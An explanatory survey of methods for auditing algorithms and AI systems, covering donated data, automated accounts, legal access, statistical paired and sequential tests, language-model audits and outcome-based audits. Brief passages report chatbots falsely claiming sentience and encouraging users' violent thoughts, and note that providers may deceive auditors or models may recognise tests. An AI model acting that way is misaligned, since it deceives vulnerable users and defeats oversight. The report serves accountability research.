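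### Records that users hand over

Donated records don't rely on users' memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories that the researchers had developed by reading logs. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with human labels about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

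These percentages describe 19 unusual people, whom Moore and colleagues recruited through publicity, journalists and the Human Line Project. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The remaining logs can show how delusional conversations develop, but ordinary conversations may contain far fewer claims of sentience. Both studies drew on the same support group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples would be.

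*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein et al., 2025) used donated data on a much larger scale. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK. Passengers' fares and drivers' pay no longer followed a simple formula based on time and distance, and Uber's share could change with every trip. Uber removed fares from drivers' weekly statements and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Drivers suspected that Uber was taking more than the 25% it had advertised.

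Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit, formally requested personal data from Uber on behalf of drivers who had authorised it to do so. A response typically contained 40 to 45 files from Uber's internal systems. The researchers received data on more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The nonprofit and a workshop of 15 drivers helped them choose what to measure. Uber had not supplied a code linking each fare to its payment, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time and checked their reading of the data with drivers.

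Uber had said that its average share remained stable, and the mean was indeed still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%. On some trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, which lowered the mean, while on others it kept over half the fare. Its share tended to be largest on expensive trips.

The effect on hourly pay depended on the definition of working time. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. By that measure, average pay after inflation fell about 3%, from £37.01 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £35.91 in the year after. With time spent waiting for a job also counted, as an employment tribunal had done, it fell about 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

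Pay also became harder to predict. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 could not predict pay in 2023. A model trained on trips from 2023 predicted pay in 2024 well, so experienced drivers may be able to relearn the pattern.

The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers with grievances may have been keener to join. Binns and colleagues found that the proportion of men among their volunteers was similar to that in other data, but 58% of the volunteers were under 40, compared with 32% of drivers in London's private-hire trade and 52% in an earlier study that used Uber's own records. Selection is less of a problem for the change in Uber's share, because the researchers could see how the fare was split on individual trips. They could not separate the effect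 of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

### Automated accounts

With automated accounts, researchers create the users themselves, so the results don't depend on who volunteers. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used such accounts to test whether TikTok treated supporters of the two main American parties alike. Every week from 30 April to early November 2024, the researchers created 21 accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. According to an earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.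 A neutral group skipped the first step.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* found that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content matching their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other party, most of it attacking Democrats. The researchers built 48 models to test whether the videos' popularity could explain the skew, and the skew was larger than any of them predicted. A survey of 1,008 American TikTok users found a similar pattern in what they remembered seeing.

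The design has limitations. Only 323 of 567 runs were usable, because phones lost their connection or TikTok detected the accounts. The usable runs came from week-old accounts that watched videos passively, so the results are weak evidence about people who have used the app for years. The researchers classified videos by their transcripts, which were available for only 23% of the distinct videos recommended, although a comparison suggested that the rest had a similar partisan mix. The training videos also differed in source, with Republican ones coming more often from independent creators and Democratic ones from officeholders. The researchers could not determine whether TikTok had designed the skew or it emerged from how the system responded to the available videos.

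### Legal and practical obstacles

TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November 2024, which ended the study before the researchers could observe the presidential inauguration. Platforms commonly ban such accounts in their terms of service, and often ban scraping too. For years American researchers feared that breaking these terms was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. One of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

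The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Act on behalf of Sandvig and other researchers who wanted to create false accounts to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that merely violating a website's terms of service was not a crime under the Act. This meant the planned research was lawful, so the court dismissed the case. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). These rulings reduced the risk of prosecution, but a company can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account. Privacy law also poses a risk to anyone who collects other people's data. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool was "insane".

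Consent from users does not prevent retaliation either. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers who ran Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but backed away from that explanation after the Commission called it inaccurate.

Companies can also raise the price of data or stop supplying it. X, formerly Twitter, ended academic researchers' free access to its programming interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that X's new prices were "astronomical" and blamed them on the rush to scrape the site for AI training data. Auditors who write their own scrapers have to repair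 them constantly as websites change.

Some researchers have called for a safe harbour, a guarantee that companies will not sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who probe AI models risk lawsuits and bans. A safe harbour would protect the Ad Observer team from losing their accounts, but it would not oblige Facebook to give them data.

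### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU has created such an obligation for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, bringing the total to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two kinds of access.

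Eligible researchers, including some at nonprofits, can apply directly to the platform for data that is already public. For internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show that the data will be secure. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children, or the measures platforms take against them. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data or disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

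The procedure for researchers to request platforms' internal data under the Digital Services Act opened on 29 October 2025. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million, in part because X had obstructed access to public data, including through terms of service that forbade eligible researchers to scrape it. This was the Commission's first finding that a company had broken the Act, and it established that terms of service do not override Article 40.

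Platforms still have considerable influence over which data they provide. The Act never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies exploit this by offering predefined datasets that are aggregated and anonymised. These may be enough to measure a topic's reach, but researchers can't use them to read individual conversations or posts in context. In a September 2026 lecture summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, the researcher Katrin Weller called access under the Act helpful but imperfect. Scott (2026) reports in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that in December 2026 the Commission gave the public six weeks to comment on how the Act has worked.

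Article 40 also leaves out most AI systems, including the screener, no matter how many people it rejected. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it has search functions and the Digital Services Act has no category for large AI services. The EU's AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to data, and Hartmann and colleagues want legislators to close this gap.

### Whether access from inside is better

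Some auditors would not want more access on a company's terms. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access "can actually be a trap", because the company controls what a visitor sees. The journalist argued that analysing outputs from outside could reveal more, since the outputs are what affect people. Applicants for access often have to say what they are looking for, which gives the company a chance to prepare. The journalist would have preferred an exemption from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to the access the EU was promising. Another auditor complained that companies mostly give access to people willing to praise them.

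Adan and colleagues found some support for this concern in twelve African projects on AI evaluation. Evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on others for computing power, funding or access to models were at most partially independent. The sample is small, and the researchers judged independence from documents, but the link is plausible because an evaluator who needs the same access next year has a reason to avoid offending the company that grants it.

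Outsiders are independent of the company, but they lack the totals needed to estimate how common a problem is. Morrin and colleagues know of 102 reports describing delusions, but not how many comparable users had none. OpenAI has the usage records to estimate such rates, and has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of mental health problems. Outsiders also struggle to establish causes. TikTok's engineers could examine the recommendation system and change one part at a time, while the outside researchers could only rule out some explanations for the skew.

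The Uber audit shows that auditors can sometimes get internal records without a company's invitation. Uber did not choose the researchers or approve their questions, but it still decided what its files contained. For a year, the field that had recorded the passenger's fare held something else, so the researchers could not calculate Uber's share for that period. A right to personal data helps only after a system has processed someone's data. If the screener is still in development, there are no rejected applicants to interview and no decisions to request.

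## Statistical tests run by querying the system

An auditor who can submit applications to the screener can test it with invented applicants, choosing how they differ and sending as many applications as the system allows. This requires only black-box access and works even before any employer has used the system.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor sends two inputs that differ in one attribute and compares the outputs. Economists first used the method on human employers. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). An auditor of a résumé-screening system could likewise submit each application twice, once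 under the name "Emily" and once under "Lakisha".

Pairs in which both applications pass or both fail show no difference, so the evidence comes from the discordant pairs, in which only one passes. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the screener passes only Emily 70 times and only Lakisha 40 times. The gap is (70 − 40) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, compares the two counts, b and c, by calculating (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). Here that is 29² / 110, or about 7.6. If names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of audits, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

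Since the applications in a pair differ only in the name, a consistent difference in results must come from the name. Comparisons of real applicants rarely support such a firm conclusion about cause. But the test only measures the effect of names. A screener could ignore names and still pass fewer people from group B because it penalises career breaks, which may be more common in that group. To detect this, the auditor would need a second test, in which one application in each pair has a career break.

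### Burden of proof

An auditor has to allow for chance before drawing a conclusion from a measured gap. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

Suppose a rule allows a gap of up to five percentage points, and the auditor starts by assuming that the screener complies. The auditor may fail a compliant screener (a false positive) or pass one that breaks the rule (a false negative). Auditors commonly limit the chance of a false positive to 5%, which is the test's significance level. The test's power is its chance of catching a real violation, and 80% is a common target.

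Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption because it determines who has to produce the evidence. Suppose an auditor submits 100 applications from each group, and the screener selects 50 from group A and 40 from group B. The measured gap is ten points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24. This evidence is too weak to overturn a presumption of either compliance or non-compliance, so the screener passes the audit under the first and fails under the second. With 1,000 applications per group and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 5.7 to 14.3, and the screener would fail under either presumption.

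The choice also affects whether companies volunteer data, since they have a strong reason to do so if they must prove compliance and none if the auditor presumes it. Cen and Alur criticise New York City's law on hiring software because its rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't state a null hypothesis. A significant result can only count against the presumption being tested. If auditors presume compliance, a fair screener will therefore rarely produce a significant result, however much data the employer provides.

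In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) object that a pass-or-fail verdict depends heavily on the chosen threshold. They prefer to report the range of plausible gaps first and decide the verdict afterwards, for example by declaring a violation only if the whole range lies above the legal limit. Auditors can report both the range and a verdict from the same data, and a reader who disagrees with the limit can then apply a different one to the range.

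### Black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur also ask what a company should have to show an auditor. They consider the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. Any of these can reveal a problem. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's post-ranking procedure gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This promoted emotional content, and Facebook's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. An auditor who had read the procedure might have questioned the weighting early on.

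Developers can obtain very different models from the same data, procedure or design, so only the finished model shows how the system will behave. Black-box access is the least intrusive way to examine it. The auditor learns little about trade secrets, can try situations that haven't yet occurred, and can reuse a test after the developer has rebuilt the model. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should always have at least black-box access.

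They also write that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is too strong, because a company could give auditors different answers from everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) sets out to solve this problem.

Setting up the hypothesis test helps the auditor see what they need beyond the minimum. An auditor cannot calculate error rates without assumptions about where the inputs come from, and sometimes about the kind of model. For the selection rates that New York requires, the auditor mainly lacks information about who applies, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for deeper access to the model. A rule that the system must *never* produce a certain output is much harder to test. If 3,000 random queries produce no violation, the auditor can be 95% confident only that violations occur on fewer than about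 one input in 1,000. Ruling out rarer violations would take more queries or some knowledge of how the model works.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or explain why the system rejected a particular person, so their position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

### How many queries a test needs

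Before starting, an auditor should work out how many queries would reveal a gap worth finding. If the two groups' true selection rates are p₁ and p₂, and the auditor submits separate applications for each group, the number needed per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power, and with less rounding the first factor is 7.85. For the two screeners with an impact ratio of 0.8, the results are:

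- **50% against 40%:** 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385 queries per group.
- **5% against 4%:** 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.01² ≈ 6,743 queries per group.

A slightly more exact formula gives 388 and 6,745, so an auditor might plan for 390 and 6,750. The stricter screener's gap is a tenth as large, which alone would require 100 times as many queries. But decisions vary less when nearly everyone fails, so the test needs only about 17 times as many.

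These figures are for testing whether a gap differs from zero. If the rule tolerates a five-point gap, the auditor has to distinguish a ten-point gap from a five-point one, which takes roughly four times as many queries.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. The auditor needs about 7.85 × s / (gap)² pairs, where s is the share of discordant pairs, in which the two applications get different decisions. Suppose the name changes the decision in 12% of pairs, with 11% favouring group A and 1% favouring group B. The gap is again ten points, but about 94 pairs, or 188 queries, are enough to detect it. If the screener often gave different answers to equivalent applications, s would be larger and the auditor would need more pairs.

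### Choosing informative queries

An auditor who knows something about the model can use fewer queries than one who sends random applications. For example, if the screener passes everyone above some cutoff on a test scored from 0 to 100, the auditor can first submit an applicant with a score of 50. If that applicant fails, the cutoff is higher, so the auditor tries 75, and continues halving the possible range with each query. Seven queries locate the cutoff to within one point. An auditor who also knows how scores are distributed in each group can then calculate each group's selection rate.

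Yan and Zhang (2022) developed this idea in *Active Fairness Auditing*. The auditor starts with a family of models known to contain the company's model. Each answer rules out every member that would have answered differently. The auditor's program then looks for the two remaining models with the largest and smallest demographic parity gaps, and chooses queries that would eliminate at least one of them. When the gaps of all remaining models lie within a range of 2ε, the auditor reports the midpoint, which is at most ε from the true gap. The estimate also remains accurate if the company later switches to another model in the family that gives the same answers to the audit's queries.

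Random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². For a model that adds up d weighted attributes and applies a cutoff, Yan and Zhang prove that the number can instead grow roughly in proportion to d, if the attributes are normally distributed. But for very flexible families of models, in some cases no method can do much better than random sampling.

They also ran small experiments on two datasets, one about criminal defendants and one about students, using 20 to 120 queries. Their method always left the narrowest range of possible gaps. Its estimates were not always the most accurate, but either it or an existing active method generally beat random sampling.

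An auditor cannot list every model that a commercial language model might be, so Hartmann and colleagues use two much smaller language models as stand-ins. They train both to reproduce the answers received so far, one with the largest possible gap in AUROC between groups and the other with the smallest. AUROC measures how well a system separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). They then query the system with the texts on which the two stand-ins disagree most.

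In one experiment, the researchers audited a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased. Their method needed 144 queries on average to reduce the error to 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. In the other, they audited OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on inferring people's occupations from their biographies. Their method needed 340 queries to reach the same error, compared with 1,748 for random sampling. With a looser target of 0.05, the difference in the second experiment was smaller, at 148 queries compared with 212.

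An auditor may save fewer queries in practice, because Hartmann and colleagues counted queries by comparing each estimate with the true gap, which a real auditor doesn't know. The auditor has to rely on the range between the two stand-ins, and this range contained the true gap less often for GPT-4.1-mini than for the hate-speech detector. Hartmann and colleagues describe the range as a working indication of uncertainty, without a guarantee, when the stand-ins differ greatly from the audited model. Retraining the stand-ins after every round also takes considerable computing power, which is a problem for the poorly funded auditors the method is meant to help.

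### Stopping early

The sample sizes above assume that the auditor fixes the number of queries in advance and analyses the data once. Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as they become significant makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance for one. An auditor who keeps checking an ordinary test indefinitely will eventually get a significant result even if the system is fair.

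Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) solve this problem in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the screener is unfair. Each round, the auditor submits one applicant from each group and multiplies the money by 1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B), where Y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. The auditor can change the stake λ between rounds but must set it before seeing the result. With a stake of 0.5, the money grows by 50% if only the applicant from A passes, shrinks by 50% if only the applicant from B passes, and otherwise stays the same.

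If the two groups have equal selection rates, the bet is fair and the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that £1 ever grows to £20 is then at most 1 in 20. An auditor who stops and reports a difference when the money reaches £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, no matter how often they check the results.

How soon the auditor can stop depends on the size of the gap. With selection rates of 50% and 40%, an auditor who knew the best stake would reach £20 after about 300 rounds. With rates of 70% and 40%, it would take about 35 rounds. Chugg and colleagues' algorithm has to learn a good stake as it goes, so it takes longer. A fixed test designed to detect a ten-point gap would use nearly 400 applications per group in both cases.

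The researchers compared the betting method with repeated conventional tests on credit and census data. Conventional tests that weren't corrected for repetition sometimes finished sooner, but only with a false positive rate above 50%. Corrected versions generally took longer than betting, by an amount that varied with the data and the settings. The betting method also works when the model changes during the audit. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the test still detected the unfairness while keeping its guaranteed error rate.

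*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends betting to audits in which the auditor also chooses whom to test along the way. For example, an auditor might notice two odd rejections of applicants with career breaks and then test more applicants from that group. The method sometimes reached a valid conclusion after only 20 observations. It can also establish that a system has passed, by rejecting the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group. This proves that no failing group exists only if the strategy would eventually find any such group.

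### What is different about language models

If the screener is built on a language model, it may give different answers to the same application. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token and researchers often treat its answers as repeatable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the probabilities themselves fluctuate, because providers process requests in batches with other customers' requests and may send identical requests to different hardware. If "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely, a tiny fluctuation can reverse the decision.

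Auditors can measure this noise by submitting some pairs whose two members are identical. They can also repeat each query, but ten answers about one applicant provide less information than one answer about each of ten applicants. The analysis has to treat related answers as a group, or it will understate the uncertainty.

The format of the question also affects an audit's result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The requests asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. In the rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race or ethnicity that the researchers measured. An auditor who always listed white applicants first could mistake this for racial bias, so auditors need to vary the order.

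Rewording the instructions also appeared to change the models' treatment of Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the researchers had accidentally put the Black and white names on different applications in that part of the study. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to find out what their method could detect. When the planted disparity was 0.50 places, the method estimated 0.48. When it was 0.10 places, the estimate was 0.08, with an interval that included zero. Any auditor who reports finding no bias should run a check like this, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the system is fair or the test was too insensitive to detect bias.

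Queries to a language model are cheap, so auditors tend to compare many models, groups and prompts at once. With 14 independent tests at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. With 36 tests, it is 84%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Vohra and Ravikiran used a less strict method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. None of their 36 main comparisons remained significant after this correction.

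The model can also change during the audit. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 language-model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months by sending the letter "x" and tracking the probabilities of the reply's first token. At the provider Fireworks, they detected nine likely changes across 14 services, a rate of 2.2 per service per year. The method doesn't distinguish the cause, so some of these may have been changes to software or hardware. Monitoring a service this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but it requires grey-box access to the probabilities. Only 23% of the services they could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter provided that access. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only text and looks for providers who secretly send some requests to a cheaper model.

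### An audit of fourteen models

Gao and colleagues used the paired method to test 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

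| Model | Share of candidates passed | Only the white name passed | Only the Black name passed | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 pairs | 443 pairs | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |
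| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

A positive gap favours white names. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured them. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer significant after the Bonferroni correction. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole advertisements because the four pairs for each job were related.

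The gaps are statistically clear but small. Llama has the largest, which corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is not far below the 3.2 percentage points that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers, but the impact ratios differ because the employers called back fewer than one applicant in ten, while GPT-3.5-turbo passed nearly everyone. The ratio was about 0.67 for the employers and 0.98 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

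Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers shape models' behaviour after the initial training on text. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they used one model from the earlier period and only one prompt throughout. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used different prompts and candidates, found an average gap of just 0.2 points in yes-or-no hiring decisions across their five models, with an interval that included zero. One of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names in the larger study. The results don't contradict each other, because an average can hide differences between models, but they are a reason not to treat either gap as a fixed property of a model. An employer's screening tool would also add its own instructions, filters and cutoffs, so neither study shows how any commercial product treats applicants.

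### What auditors need from the company

The comparison of Black and white names took 48,048 queries per model. At one query per second, that is about 13 hours. If a provider allowed only 500 queries a day, the test would take 96 days. A service that changed 2.2 times a year would have a 44% chance of changing during that time, so a low rate limit can invalidate a test as well as delay it. The auditor needs a version that the company promises not to change, or at least a log of changes. The auditor can also repeat a fixed set of queries throughout the audit to check for changes.

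The auditor also needs the company's permission, because a company that notices thousands of invented applications may block them. On a live system, the applications could also waste recruiters' time or displace real candidates. A separate test copy avoids these problems, but the auditor then needs evidence that the copy has the same settings as the live screener.

### Whether artificial inputs resemble real ones

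A common objection to these tests is that invented applicants may not resemble real ones. Hartmann and colleagues criticise template-based tests for this reason and used real comments and biographies instead. Gao and colleagues used real advertisements but invented candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles, all synthetic, for each of their three areas. Names are also an imperfect signal of race because they suggest social class too, and a model may respond differently to dialect or a photograph. Unrealistic inputs can also help a model recognise a test.

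In a paired test, the mix of strong, borderline and weak candidates matters more than how realistic each application is. Suppose a screener treats groups A and B alike when candidates are clearly strong or clearly weak, but passes all borderline candidates from group A and only half of those from group B. If 20% of real applicants are borderline, the gap in pass rates is ten percentage points. If only 5% of the auditor's invented applicants are borderline, the test will find a gap of 2.5 points. The test correctly shows that the screener discriminates, and its figure is accurate for the invented applicants, but it far understates the gap among real ones.

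The auditor can correct the estimate by weighting the results. Each borderline result would count 20 / 5 = 4 times, and each of the others 80 / 95 = 0.84 times. Chugg and colleagues build such weights into their betting test, which then needs more queries. To set the weights, the auditor has to know how common borderline candidates are among actual applicants. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that auditors working without a company's cooperation are unlikely to know the distribution of its data. For the screener, the auditor would need the employer's records of who has applied.

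## Statistical analysis of real decisions and outcomes

An auditor with an employer's records can see who really applied and does not have to guess how common borderline candidates are. If the records also show how people later performed, the auditor can calculate error rates, such as how often the screener rejects people who could do the job. Tests with invented applicants cannot produce these rates because those applicants have no job performance to measure.

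### What outcomes add to selection rates

Suppose the screener has judged 500 real applicants from each group, and the auditor knows which of them were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 200 |
| Selected | 250 | 200 |
| Selected and qualified | 240 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 250 / 500 = 50% | 200 / 500 = 40% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected (true positive rate) | 240 / 300 = 80% | 150 / 200 = 75% |
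| Share of unqualified applicants selected (false positive rate) | 10 / 200 = 5% | 50 / 300 = 17% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified (precision) | 240 / 250 = 96% | 150 / 200 = 75% |

The outcome data show that qualified applicants from group B are slightly less likely to pass the screener than those from group A, but unqualified applicants from B are more than three times as likely to pass as those from A. The selection rates alone suggest only that the screener disadvantages B. If the screener had passed qualified and unqualified applicants from B at the same rates as those from A, it would have selected 160 qualified and 15 unqualified people from B, or 35% of the group. The gap in selection rates would then have been 15 points instead of ten.

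Selection totals can't show any of this. If 190 of the 200 people selected from B had been qualified, the total would have been the same, but the screener's true positive rate for B would have been 95%.

Error rates are also calculated from fewer people than selection rates are. The five-point gap among qualified applicants has a 95% confidence interval from about −2.5 to 12.5 points, so it may be due to chance. The 12-point gap among unqualified applicants is almost certainly not due to chance, since its interval runs from about 6 to 17 points.

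### Who counts as qualified

An employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. Even if it hired all 450 selected applicants, it could calculate only the last row of the table. The true positive rates also depend on the 60 qualified people it rejected from A and the 50 it rejected from B, whose work it never saw.

The employer could interview or hire a random sample of rejected applicants, or ask experts to rate the applications without knowing the screener's decisions. But these judgements also contain errors. If the experts wrongly rated 12 of the 50 qualified applicants rejected from B as unqualified, the measured rate for B would be 150 / 188, or 80%, and the gap would disappear. Performance ratings contain similar errors if the managers who write them are prejudiced.

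In other cases the outcomes exist, but auditors can't get them. According to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), Lighthouse Reports was refused outcome data on privacy grounds while investigating welfare fraud scoring, and compared selection rates instead.

### COMPAS and a health-risk score

ProPublica's well-known 2016 audit of COMPAS, Northpointe's program for scoring defendants, required each person's score and a record of whether that person had reoffended. ProPublica obtained individual-level data through a public records request and found a higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones.

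Northpointe defended the program with a different measure. Among defendants with similar scores, it argued, similar shares of each race went on to reoffend. Both sides could be right, because the error rates are tied together:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × true positive rate

For the screener, p is the share of a group that is qualified and v is the precision. With group B's figures, the formula gives a false positive rate of (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.25 / 0.75) × 0.75, or 17%, as in the table. If an engineer adjusted the screener until both groups had a true positive rate of 80% and a precision of 90%, it would still pass 13% of the unqualified applicants from A and only 6% of those from B, because 60% of A and 40% of B are qualified. Unless a system is perfect, it can't equalise the true positive rate, precision and false positive rate across groups with different values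 of p.

Zaccour and colleagues blame disputes like the one over COMPAS largely on auditors' poor access. Better access could have settled some of the arguments, such as whether ProPublica's data lacked some of the program's inputs, but not the argument over which kind of error matters most.

The other case is a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' future medical costs, and the health system used the prediction as a measure of need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Comparing the scores with costs alone would have shown little wrong, so the researchers also needed data on patients' health, which they had because a hospital was working with them. According to Zaccour and colleagues, this cooperation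 also allowed them to correct the problem.

### A college's early warning system

In *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) used outcomes to trace disparities through a system from the training data to the final decision. Centennial College in Ontario uses the system to decide which new students need support. The system estimates each student's probability of completing their programme, then labels the top half low risk, the next 27% medium risk and the bottom 23% high risk. The team's earlier interviews at the college had suggested that the system turned existing inequities into policy, but couldn't show at which stage this happened.

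The researchers did not have the working model, so they trained a copy using the design specifications and 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019, all provided by the college. They then analysed the copy's predictions for 15,461 students.

The paper does not define a "positive" prediction, but its accuracy figures are consistent only if the term means predicted success. On that reading, the copy wrongly predicted success for 32% of the domestic women who did not complete their programme, compared with 23% of the men. This error rate was 61% for domestic students aged 36 to 40, compared with 20% for those aged 19 and 20. Among domestic students who completed, the copy wrongly predicted failure for 17% of the men and 10% of the women.

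The training data help explain this pattern. Among domestic students, 73% of women and 59% of men completed their programmes. The system uses sex and age as inputs, so it can learn to predict better outcomes for anyone in a group that has done well in the past.

Among students who did not complete, 74% of men and 63% of women were in the high-risk tier. McConvey and colleagues estimate that about 300 more men a year receive intensive support as a result, and argue that the tiers amplify the disparity. Their evidence for amplification is modest, because most of the gap already existed in the copy's predictions, which identified 77% of the domestic men who did not complete and 68% of the women. A clearer fault is that the tiers give a student with a 41% chance of completing the same medium-risk label as one with an 80% chance.

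The copy may differ from the working system. The researchers also had no data on race, disability, who received support, or whether it helped. The college counts students who transfer elsewhere as unsuccessful, so some students the system appeared to miss may have needed no help.

### What auditors lose when they get protected data

Few organisations hand over records as complete as the college's. Many cite privacy and offer totals, partial records or artificial data instead. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to measure how much this affects the results.

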